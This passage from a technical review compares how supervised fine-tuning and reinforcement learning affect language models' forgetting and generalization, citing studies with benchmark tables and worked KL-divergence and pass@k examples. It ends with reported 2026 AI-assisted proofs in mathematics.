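| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5 | 41.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

The NuminaMath solutions made the model worse on all five tests, including mathematics, and nearly halved its programming score. Other solutions to the same problems improved the model, so a developer who had tried only the NuminaMath solutions might have wrongly concluded that SFT on mathematics damages a model.

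Ren and colleagues attribute the difference between training on NuminaMath and training on Qwen3-32B's final solutions to quality. But the solutions also come from different sources. Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the model being trained, so its solutions were probably closer to what that model would have written. The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from missing steps and how much from an unfamiliar style.

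The Countdown result is the most surprising, because the game is narrower than school arithmetic and closely resembles the card game in which Chu and colleagues had found that SFT failed to generalize. After training to imitate long worked attempts at the game, the model improved in science and programming and almost tripled its score on AIME24. The attempts contain habits useful elsewhere, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Instruction following still fell by about 3 points, presumably because the model got no practice in it from the game.

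Training on long reasoning about programming also improved the model's mathematics. After training only on code, the model scored 60.3% on AIME24, compared with 66.0% after training only on mathematics and 14.7% before either. On LiveCodeBench, the code-trained model scored 66.9% and the mathematics-trained model 55.1%. Training on the tested subject gave an advantage of about 6 points in mathematics and 12 in programming, but training on code alone produced most of the improvement in mathematics.

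### How strong the original model must be

These benefits varied with the model's size. Of four Qwen3 models trained on the same mathematics data, the largest, with 14 billion weights, improved most broadly. Those with 4 and 8 billion recovered less, and the smallest, with 1.7 billion, gained little or got worse on every test. The smallest also kept writing long replies, which suggests that it never got beyond imitating the length of the training examples.

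Size alone doesn't determine the result. InternLM2.5-20B-Base is larger than any of these Qwen3 models but started with weaker reasoning. Training on long mathematical solutions raised its score on MATH500 from 53.7% to 80.3% and on GPQA from 20.9% to 41.4%. But after eight epochs its score on IFEval, which measures instruction following, was still below its original level, at 46.9% compared with 51.1%. Training on Countdown had considerably improved the Qwen3 models' mathematics, but it raised InternLM's MATH500 score by less than a point.

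Even for strong models, the improvement wasn't universal, since the same long-reasoning data weakened refusals of harmful requests.

### Whether the subject, the method or the solutions did the damage

Both studies found that training on a narrow subject doesn't have to reduce performance elsewhere. In the first, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved all 12 scores, and in the second, SFT on verified mathematical reasoning improved programming, science and instruction following. A developer can therefore predict the likely side effects better from the training method than from the choice of problems.

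The two studies don't consistently favor either method. Ren and colleagues ran GRPO on their own problems, with the same starting model, batch size and number of updates as their eight-epoch SFT run. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, two in mathematics and three in other subjects, while results on instruction following and other general abilities were mixed. The researchers don't conclude that SFT is generally better, because they didn't match the amount of computing and GRPO depends heavily on the design of the reward. SFT also learned from a stronger model's solutions, while GRPO had only the final answers, but SFT had the same advantage in the first study and did worse.

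By 2026, the first team had changed its explanation. The conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes successful transfer mainly to on-policy training, in which the model learns from text it has just written, whether the training signal comes from rewards or from supervised learning. On this view, when SFT harms a model, the usual cause is that the model did not write the solutions it learned from. The second study shows that solutions from another source can also work well if their answers are verified and the model is capable and gets enough training.

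Both controlled experiments started with base models, so they don't show what happens to a finished assistant. A base model has had little or no training in following instructions, so practice answering any kind of question during SFT can raise its scores. An assistant can already follow instructions and answer questions, and it could lose those abilities. All seven instruction-tuned models in the survey that were then trained by SFT got worse at non-reasoning tasks, and the mathematics models that Tang and colleagues examined got worse at following instructions. A developer adapting an assistant would need to check whether longer training restores these abilities, because Ren and colleagues observed that recovery in a different kind of model.

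## Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less, and when it does not

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant. They trained dozens of copies with one method or the other, varying the settings, to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. They then tested each copy on its new skill and on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

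Training so many copies makes the comparison fairer, since a single SFT run can cause a lot of forgetting just because its learning rate was too high. The researchers compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As the new skill improved, the older scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where it accompanied even small gains. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion weights.

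They also taught the robot policy OpenVLA to pick up a can in a simulator, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning again preserved the old skill better.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's outputs have moved from the original model's on the new task. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt with possible outputs y, it is

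> KL(old ‖ new) = Σ p_old(y) · ln( p_old(y) / p_new(y) ), summed over all y.

The divergence is zero when the two models give every output the same probability. It grows when the new model gives low probability to outputs the old model often produced. The researchers average it over the new task's prompts.

Suppose a model can attempt a problem by method A, B or C, and only A and B give the correct answer.

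| Model | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | KL(old ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| Near policy | 72% | 18% | 10% | 0.51 |
| Far policy | 5% | 85% | 10% | 1.42 |

For the near policy, the sum is 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.72) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.18) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. Both new policies are right 90% of the time, so measuring accuracy doesn't distinguish them. But the far policy almost never uses method A, which the original model used four times as often as B. If the same change affects another task that needs A, the far policy will do badly there.

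### Why the model's own correct answers keep it close

The simplest form of reinforcement learning samples attempts from the model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. Of 100 attempts by the original model, about 40 use A, 10 use B and 50 use C. Discarding the wrong attempts leaves A and B in a ratio of 4 to 1, and training on them makes both methods more probable and C less so. The next round samples from the updated model. If each round fits the kept attempts exactly, the ratio of A to B stays at 4 to 1, and the model passes through the near policy on its way to 100% accuracy.

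If SFT uses examples from a teacher who always chooses B, training raises the probability of B at the expense of A, even though A is also correct, and leads towards the far policy. SFT would lead to the near policy too if the teacher used A and B in a ratio of 4 to 1.

A short derivation shows why keeping the ratio is the smallest possible change. Let c be the original model's chance of a correct answer, and let p* be its distribution over correct answers alone, here 80% A and 20% B. For any policy q that always answers correctly,

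> KL(q ‖ old) = KL(q ‖ p*) − ln c.

The last term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only if q equals p*. With c = 0.5, the distance from the original is 0.69 for p* and 2.30 for a policy that always uses B.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated reinforcement learning also reaches the closest solution, but only if the set of policies the model can represent has a convenient mathematical structure. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition. Ordinary training steps can also change the ratio. Cheng and colleagues note that, without a KL penalty, the model in their theory settles on whichever valid strategies were most probable at the start. In the example, that would be A alone, at a distance of 0.92, still much closer than B alone. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classifies the effect as implicit regularization, a restraint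 that comes from the training procedure rather than an added penalty.

### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network and an artificial task so that they could test the idea on hundreds of runs. The network labels pictures of handwritten digits, and a label counts as right if it is even for an even digit or odd for an odd digit, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all right for a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and the researchers measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing after further training on digits alone. In one SFT version, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit the label 1.

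On the toy digit task, a quadratic function of KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting between runs (R² = 0.96). Reinforcement learning and SFT runs fell on the same curve. The evidence is weaker for the language models, where the R² was only 0.71. The researchers attribute the lower figure to noisy estimates.

Other measures did worse on the toy task. Changes in the weights accounted for 34–58% of the variation, depending on the measure, and changes in the internal activations for 52–55%. The distance that features moved was also a poor guide to robustness in Tomihari and Sato's language-model experiment. The curve uses KL(old ‖ new), whereas the derivation above uses KL(new ‖ old), which did nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93.

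If forgetting depends on how close the trained model stays to the original, SFT should also forget little when its examples are close to what the original model would produce. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labelling closest to the original model's outputs, and a network trained on it with SFT forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on answers written by a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

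Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in using the model's own answers, but it usually also lowers the probability of wrong ones. The researchers separated these two differences on the chemistry task with four training methods:

| Source of the answers | Trains on correct answers only | Also trains against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
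| Other models | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

The gap came from the source of the answers. In 1–0 Reinforce, the procedure from the example above, the reward is used only to select which attempts to keep. The SFT answers had also passed a correctness check, so selecting correct answers can't explain the gap.

### Strategies that training rewards and strategies that other tasks need

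Staying close to the original on the new task doesn't ensure good results on others. Cheng and colleagues analyse this with a simplified model that first chooses a strategy z and then carries it out. Let cᵢ be the overlap between a new prompt x′ and training prompt xᵢ, calculated from features that stay fixed during training. They prove that reinforcement learning changes the choice of strategy on the new prompt as follows:

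> p_new(z | x′) ∝ p_old(z | x′) · Πᵢ [ p_new(z | xᵢ) / p_old(z | xᵢ) ]^cᵢ.

If training triples a strategy's probability on one closely related problem (cᵢ = 1), the strategy's weight on the new prompt also triples, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

After long training, the model keeps only the strategies with the most support from related training problems. In reinforcement learning, a problem supports every strategy that solves it, whereas in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) it supports only the strategy in its demonstration.

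Suppose a model trains on two problems that are equally related to a new one. Each training problem can be solved by algebra or by listing all the cases. The demonstrations use only algebra, but the new problem requires listing. At first the model chooses algebra 30% of the time, listing 20% and a useless strategy 50%. Reinforcement learning rewards algebra and listing equally, so the useless strategy disappears and listing rises to 40%. SFT trains the model only on algebra, so listing falls to zero.

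If we add a third, equally related training problem that only algebra can solve, three problems support algebra and two support listing, so reinforcement learning also drives listing to zero. In this theory, reinforcement learning forgets less because it usually keeps more strategies, but it can still suppress the one that an unfamiliar task needs. The result describes an extreme limit and leaves out the changes in features that real training causes.

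The experiments in the same paper include several exceptions to the usual pattern. Besides reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues used SFT to train their Qwen and Gemma models on mathematics. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen SFT | Qwen RL | Gemma before | Gemma SFT | Gemma RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
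| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| CodeContests | 21.0 | 11.9 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 | 21.0 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |

On GPQA-Diamond, the Qwen SFT model beat both the RL model in the table and another trained on mathematics and programming, which scored 49.7%. The demonstrations came from the larger Qwen3-32B, so their strategies may have suited the Qwen model. The same demonstrations made Gemma worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics and Qwen worse on ten of them. The Qwen SFT model had also improved much more in mathematics than the RL model, so its lead in science may come from what it learned from a stronger teacher.

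Reinforcement learning lowered the Qwen model's score on six of those 14 tests and Gemma's on ten, though nine of Gemma's losses were smaller than 5 points. Qwen's IFEval score fell, whereas Huan and colleagues found a slight rise with the same base model.

Some failures had little to do with lost knowledge. In one tool-use example, the Qwen RL model made the correct request, then simulated further conversation and repeated the request, which made the answer wrong. The very low SFT scores on tool use may also be due to the test's limit of 4,096 tokens, because those models reasoned at length before answering.

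### When a model goes on to learn something else

A developer may also want a model to keep a newly learned skill through the next round of training. In *Mind the Domain Gap*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with either SFT or GRPO, using the same 19,000 problems and about the same number of training tokens. They then trained each version for ten steps with SFT on incorrect mathematical solutions, faulty programs or article summaries. The table shows how much of its mathematics accuracy each version kept, averaged over three tests.

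| Later training | SFT version | RL version | RL lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect mathematics | 50.0% | 49.7% | −0.3 (−7.5 to 6.2) |
| Faulty programs | 78.0% | 84.3% | 6.3 (−5.0 to 15.4) |
| Article summaries | 72.6% | 95.0% | 22.4 (13.1 to 31.8) |

The RL version had a clear advantage only after training on summaries. This limits the earlier finding more than it contradicts it, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured what a model forgets while learning by reinforcement, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured whether the new skill lasts.

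The later training on mathematics and on summaries differed in more than subject. The mathematics examples were deliberately wrong, while the summaries were ordinary, and the summary batches were about 16 times larger. After training on the wrong solutions, the RL version hit the length limit on 59.6% of its answers to one test, up from 3.0%, so part of its drop in performance came from failing to stop writing.

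Jiang and colleagues explain the results by the geometry of the weight changes. They split the change in each weight matrix into independent directions, ranked by strength, using a standard method called singular value decomposition. The SFT and RL changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.003, so the two versions had learned mathematics in different ways. The RL change was much more concentrated:

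| Measure | SFT version | RL version |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weight change in the strongest direction of each matrix | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| Mathematics gain with only the eight strongest directions kept | 27.4% | 83.1% |
| Mathematics gain with only the strongest direction removed | 94.6% | 81.0% |

A few directions thus carry most of the skill that the RL version learned. The skill survives if later training does not change those directions, but much of it is lost at once if they are disturbed. This account is plausible, but the researchers did not measure which of these directions the later training altered. By their figures, SFT had also moved these weights about 19 times as far overall as RL had.

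Another control also suggests that the source of the answers matters. Jiang and colleagues used SFT to train a fresh copy of the original model on correct solutions written by the RL version. This copy kept 86.4% of its mathematics accuracy after the faulty programs and 92.1% after the summaries, both close to the RL version's results, but only 43.8% after the incorrect mathematics.

KL divergence explains these results less well. During training on summaries, the RL version's divergence from the original Qwen model on that kind of text rose from about 0.045 to 0.31, while the SFT version's rose only from 0.36 to 0.40. Yet the RL version kept more of its mathematical ability. This isn't a direct test of the earlier curve, which measures a model's divergence from its state just before the new training.

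The pattern was also weaker in a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where the RL version led by 6.0 points after incorrect mathematics, 9.5 after faulty programs and 10.5 after summaries. The difference between the 6.0-point and 10.5-point leads could easily be due to chance.

### Answers lost behind a stable average

All these experiments compare average scores, which can stay the same while a model loses some correct answers and gains others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) instead compared a model's answers to individual questions before and after further training, in nearly 30 cases. They counted how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right.

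On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are lucky guesses. For questions with k options, and accuracies a before training and b after it, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share lost by chance as

> chance losses = (1 − a)/(k − 1) · (1 − b).

Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test both before and after training, but 12% of its answers change from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. The formula gives chance losses of 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, so the model lost 9% of the answers beyond what chance explains, even though its average accuracy did not change. The correction assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options when it doesn't know the answer.

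Harmon and colleagues found that training base models to reason produced large gains in mathematics and logic, while losses, after correction, were mostly below 10%. But losses were moderate (10–20%) for general knowledge and higher for questions about culture. Models trained further on a narrow set of programming problems lost many correct answers in all areas, partly because they replied with numbers or Python code when the test required a letter.

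The survey groups reinforcement learning with SFT because the two looked similar on these measures. This seems to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' findings, but the surveyed models differed in their starting points, data and amount of training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training method. Averaging old and new weights, which had worked well for CLIP, did not reliably reduce the losses.

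Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of 377 programming contest problems before and after training a model with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose from 19.7% to 31.6%. However, the trained model never solved 22 problems that the original had solved at least once, while it solved 12 that the original never had. The original model had solved one of the 22 in 375 of its 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the numbers first, but every program the trained model wrote for that problem was too slow.

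### Why closeness on the new task says little about rare inputs

KL divergence on the new task is also an average, so a complete change on a rare prompt can have little effect on it. Suppose the original model answers some prompt correctly 99% of the time and the new model only 1% of the time. The divergence on that prompt is about 4.5. If the prompt makes up one in 10,000 of the task's prompts, it adds only 0.00045 to the average, less than a thousandth of the near policy's total in the earlier example.

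The change in a model's outputs is measured only on prompts from the new task, so two models can give identical outputs on every mathematics problem and still respond differently to a medical question. Shenfeld and colleagues found that change on the new task is linked in practice to change elsewhere, presumably because the same weights produce both outputs, but they don't know the mechanism. They also compared how models internally represent random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the same structure as in the original model, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the one trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56. This suggests that reinforcement learning changes the representation of ordinary text less, but it is weak evidence about unusual requests, which a sample of Wikipedia paragraphs would hardly contain.

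## Reinforcement learning on competition problems, tested on changed problems

In the November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever offered two explanations for why models that do well on hard tests still fail at simple things. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model brings back the first. The explanation he called more whimsical is that RL makes models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused". The other is that developers base training tasks on tests, and models generalize poorly from those tasks to anything else.

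Sutskever then compared two hypothetical students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate variations.

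The two explanations predict different results. If RL itself narrows a model, the model should do worse on some unfamiliar problems than it did before training. If the choice of training tasks is the cause, its scores on unfamiliar problems should stay about the same. Testing the model only after training can't distinguish between these possibilities or rule out a weakness it already had. The student analogy can't distinguish between them either, because the first student hasn't become worse at anything, and Sutskever credits the second with an "it" factor that has nothing to do with practising less.

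### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the same model before and after RL. They built 40 problem generators, each producing variants of one type of mathematics problem at a chosen difficulty. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

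In the simplest test, the model practised the two easiest levels of a problem type and then attempted the third. On average, accuracy rose by 38 points at the practised difficulty and by 19 on the harder problems, according to a summary by team member Dziri (2025), also titled *OMEGA*. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, training raised accuracy from 30% to 91% at the practised levels, and the model scored 83% on harder puzzles. The benefit disappeared as problems got harder still. At the fifth level of greatest-common-divisor problems, the model scored 3% both before and after training, even when it had practised the first four levels. The training failed to generalize to that level, but it did not lower accuracy there.

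For the test of combined skills, the model was trained on two skills separately and then tested on problems that needed both. One pair of skills was finding the rank of a matrix (the number of independent rows) and calculating probabilities for shuffled letters. The combined problem was to count the choices of three integers that give a particular matrix a rank of exactly 3.

Other test problems looked familiar but called for a new strategy. In training, the model found the rank of small matrices, usually by eliminating entries row by row. In the test, it might get an n × n matrix with a 1 wherever the row and column numbers add up to an even number, and a 0 elsewhere. Every row is either 1, 0, 1, 0, … or 0, 1, 0, 1, …, so the rank is 2 however large n is.

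| Training problems | Test problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated polygons and letter patterns | Both skills combined | 5% | 20% |
| Matrix rank and shuffled letters | Both skills combined | 30% | 38% |
| Linear equations and common divisors | Rank and letters combined | 30% | 12% |
| Matrix rank | Rank problems needing a new strategy | 70% | 40% |

The gains in the first two rows are unusually large, since most combinations gained less than 6 points. On most problems that needed a new strategy, the model scored below 20% before training and often 0% after it.

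The last two rows show losses. Accuracy on ordinary rank problems rose by 56 points while accuracy on the unusual ones fell by 30, so training seems to have strengthened one method and weakened another that the model could already use. This fits Cheng and colleagues' theory. But each of these test sets had only 20 to 50 problems, so a 30-point fall could be as few as six answers, and Sun and colleagues did not repeat the training to measure chance variation.

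### Training on one subject and testing on the others

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 public models trained by RL with the same models before that training, using 16 tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

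Accuracy outside the training subjects fell for 12 of the 18 models, but the average drop is due to three models that lost more than 23 points each. The other 15 gained 1.3 points on average. RL also lowered accuracy *within* the training subjects for eight of the 18, so some of these models may simply have been trained poorly.

Scoring may account for some of the losses too. Fino1-8B, one of the three models with the largest losses, was trained on finance. Its accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical test with three possible answers, fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. Guessing would give about 33%, so both before and after that training, the model probably gave most of its answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

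Hu and colleagues then ran their own experiment, which removes the differences between developers. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason by imitation, and trained three copies of it. Each copy was trained on 40,000 problems from one category, either mathematics, programming or knowledge-heavy subjects. Mathematics training also improved programming, but both mathematics and programming training lowered accuracy in the knowledge-heavy subjects. Training on the knowledge-heavy subjects improved mathematics but lowered accuracy in the knowledge-heavy subjects themselves. Hu and colleagues suggest that legal, medical and financial questions have too little in common for training on some to help with the rest.

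They repeated the mathematics training with a different algorithm, DAPO, and with a different starting model. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Starting model and algorithm | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DAPO | +4.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO | +6.5 | +1.4 |

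The experiment shows a small loss in the other subjects for one model and a small gain for another. Hu and colleagues treat the three runs as agreeing because the gap between the columns is about 5 points each time, but the Llama model had that gap even though it improved in the other subjects as well, by a statistically significant amount.

The gap also widened during mathematics training, then levelled off after about one pass through the problems. This is the closest these studies come to comparing 100 hours with 10,000, though a gap can widen just because mathematics performance keeps improving.

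Training on broader material may help similarly in mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* reports that RL on chat prompts, with a learned scoring model as the reward, improved mathematics and code almost as much as RL on mathematics did. The reverse didn't hold, since responses to open-ended requests improved only with the learned scoring model.

### Difficulty, distance and false premises

Developers usually check generalization by holding back some problems from the benchmark. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, argue that this check has stopped working for RL. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and another on the test problems themselves. They compared the two with a measure called the oracle performance gap:

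> gap = (test score after training on the test problems − test score after training on the training problems) / test score after training on the test problems.

With RL, both copies scored 74.0%, up from 68.8% before training, so there was practically no gap. With SFT, the scores were 64.2% and 42.0%, a relative gap of 35%. Chen and colleagues conclude that unseen problems from the same benchmark reveal little about an RL model. The result may also be good news, because the model evidently learned almost nothing that applied only to its practice problems. Either way, a test of robustness needs problems that differ from the training set in a specific way.

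They tried three such differences. For difficulty, they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort problems into five levels, and trained a separate copy on each level. These are some of the results for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 40 test problems per level:

| Training | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 5 (hardest) | All five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 22.5% | 69.0% |
| Level 1 problems | 97.5% | 32.5% | 72.0% |
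| Level 5 problems | 95.0% | 47.5% | 78.5% |

Practice on easy problems raised accuracy on the hardest level by 10 points, from the untrained model's 22.5% (top row) to 32.5% (middle row), though practice on hard problems raised it more. Chen and colleagues take the drop from 97.5% to 32.5% in the middle row as a sign of shallow rules that collapse on hard problems, but that comparison leaves out the improvement over the untrained model.

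The researchers used a text encoder to measure how far apart 44,785 problems were in meaning. They trained each model on 2,000 closely related problems and tested it on five groups of 80, each further from the training set than the last. The table gives the change from the untrained model in percentage points.

| Model | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
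| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

This does look like erosion, but only on the problems furthest from the training problems, where the loss is equivalent to two or three problems out of 80. The steady decline in both models is stronger evidence than the final losses. It suggests that the benefit of narrow RL shrinks as problems differ more from those used in training, and may eventually become a small disadvantage.

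For the third test, Chen and colleagues replaced a familiar rule with a false one and told the model to use it. One problem stated that subtraction comes before multiplication and asked for the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under this rule the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the denominator is −2, so the answer is 3. The trained model used the ordinary order and answered 1. Accuracy fell from 74.8% on standard problems to 41.2% on problems with false rules for the larger trained model, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one.

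The researchers did not test the models before RL, so we can't tell whether RL caused the weakness. The ordinary order of operations appears throughout the pretraining data, so the original models may well have ignored the new rule just as often. Chu and colleagues did compare models before and after RL on a card game, and found that RL improved performance under changed rules.

### Tasks a model solves always, sometimes or never

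A model can also lose solutions while its accuracy on a single attempt rises, as Cheng and colleagues found with programming problems. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same effect in tasks where a model must use tools over several steps, such as finding a product in a simulated web shop. It compares 14 public models with their pretrained versions, giving each 128 attempts per task. The pretrained versions received some help, including a simple prompt and lenient reading of their tool requests.

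The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model made n attempts at a task and c succeeded, the estimate is

> pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are failures.

Suppose there are two tasks and four attempts at each. The original model solves each task once. There are 6 ways to choose two of the four attempts at a task, and 3 of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%. The table adds two possible results of further training.

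| Hypothetical model | Task A | Task B | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Sharpened | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Better at both | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The sharpened model does twice as well with one attempt per task, equally well with two, and worse with three or more. Its attempts at a given task either all succeed or all fail, so trying again never helps.

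Oh and colleagues found this pattern in real models. With Gemma-4-31B in the web shop, the share of tasks changed as follows:

| Gemma-4-31B | Solved in all 128 attempts | Solved in some | Solved in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.0% | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| Post-trained | 26.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |

The pretrained model overtook the post-trained one at about three attempts. The pretrained version of the smallest Gemma model, with 4 billion weights, still hadn't overtaken its post-trained version after 128 attempts.

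To put one number on the effect, they measure how much a model gains from repeated attempts, scaled by how often a first attempt fails:

> S(K) = Σ (pass@K − pass@k) / ((K − 1) · (1 − pass@1)), summed over k from 1 to K − 1
>
> sharpening tax = S(K) of the pretrained model − S(K) of the post-trained model.

In the example with K = 4, the original model has S = (0.75 + 0.50 + 0.25)/(3 × 0.75) = 0.67 and the sharpened model has S = 0, so the tax is 0.67. With 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and test.

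A positive tax doesn't always mean a model has lost solutions. The hypothetical model that is better at both tasks has S = 0.25/(3 × 0.25) = 0.33, so its tax is also 0.33. It beats the original at every number of attempts but has less to gain from further attempts. The count of 36 therefore overstates how often training reduced the range of tasks a model could solve, and the direct comparison of pass@128 is a better guide.

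The public models had also gone through several kinds of post-training, whose details their developers have not fully disclosed. Oh and colleagues isolated the effect of RL by using PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two small puzzles. Sokoban involves pushing boxes into place, and FrozenLake involves crossing a grid without falling into holes.

| Puzzle | Training | pass@1 | pass@128 |
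|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | None | 20.7% | 76.6% |
| Sokoban | PPO | 46.5% | 55.0% |
| Sokoban | PPO with adjusted randomness | 61.1% | 69.7% |
| FrozenLake | None | 26.3% | 89.1% |
| FrozenLake | PPO | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| FrozenLake | PPO with adjusted randomness | 65.0% | 80.0% |

This is the clearest support in these studies for Sutskever's more whimsical explanation. RL more than doubled the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but the trained model failed all 128 attempts at some puzzles that the original could occasionally solve, even though it had trained on the same kind of puzzle.

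Part of the loss was avoidable. In the adjusted version, the researchers made the model's attempts more random on puzzles it kept failing and less random on those it had mastered. Both scores improved, probably because the model solved hard puzzles more often, which gave training more successes to reinforce. Even ordinary RL was an improvement for a user who asks once and takes the answer. The lost solutions matter to someone who can run many attempts and recognise a correct one.

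### Evidence that RL can broaden a model

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) review the dispute in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and find support for both sides. In some papers, the trained model gets many attempts and the original only a few, or the test problems were already in the model's pretraining data. When Tu and colleagues matched the conditions, several well-known gains shrank or disappeared. But they also cite experiments in which long RL runs, with a KL penalty and periodic resets, reached solutions that repeated sampling from the original model did not. A reward for unlikely but correct answers also widened the range of theorems a model could prove. Narrowing therefore seems to depend on how developers set up the training.

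Training on a narrow task can also improve a model's performance on other mathematics. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples, first by imitation and then by RL, and tested it on standard benchmarks absent from the training data. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after RL. Much of the first gain came from learning to give answers in the required form, so the 10-point gain from RL is better evidence of transfer. Huan and colleagues' results are stronger evidence, because their model also improved in other subjects.

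### From contest problems to research proofs

All the controlled experiments used fairly small models, while the strongest systems can now do much more than solve contest problems. Hu and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 100% on the 2025 AIME by late 2025. Less than a year later, AI systems were contributing to research.

Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reports that in August 2026, an unreleased research version of Claude, Anthropic's model, obtained a new result related to the distribution of prime numbers. According to Anthropic, staff had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, and it failed but produced the new result as a by-product. The same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex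 structure, meaning that complex numbers can serve as consistent coordinates on it. Quanta Magazine reports that the paper, written using Claude, is nearly 100 pages long.

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Claude had earlier produced a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days according to Anthropic, but this is weaker evidence of new ideas because it translated an existing proof.

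No proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed to include in the training data, so a heavily trained model can contribute to solving a problem very different from exercises with known answers. This makes it hard to argue that training on checkable problems confines a model to the methods it has practised. OMEGA's finding that RL rarely produced new strategies may reflect a small model and 1,000 practice problems more than a limit of RL.

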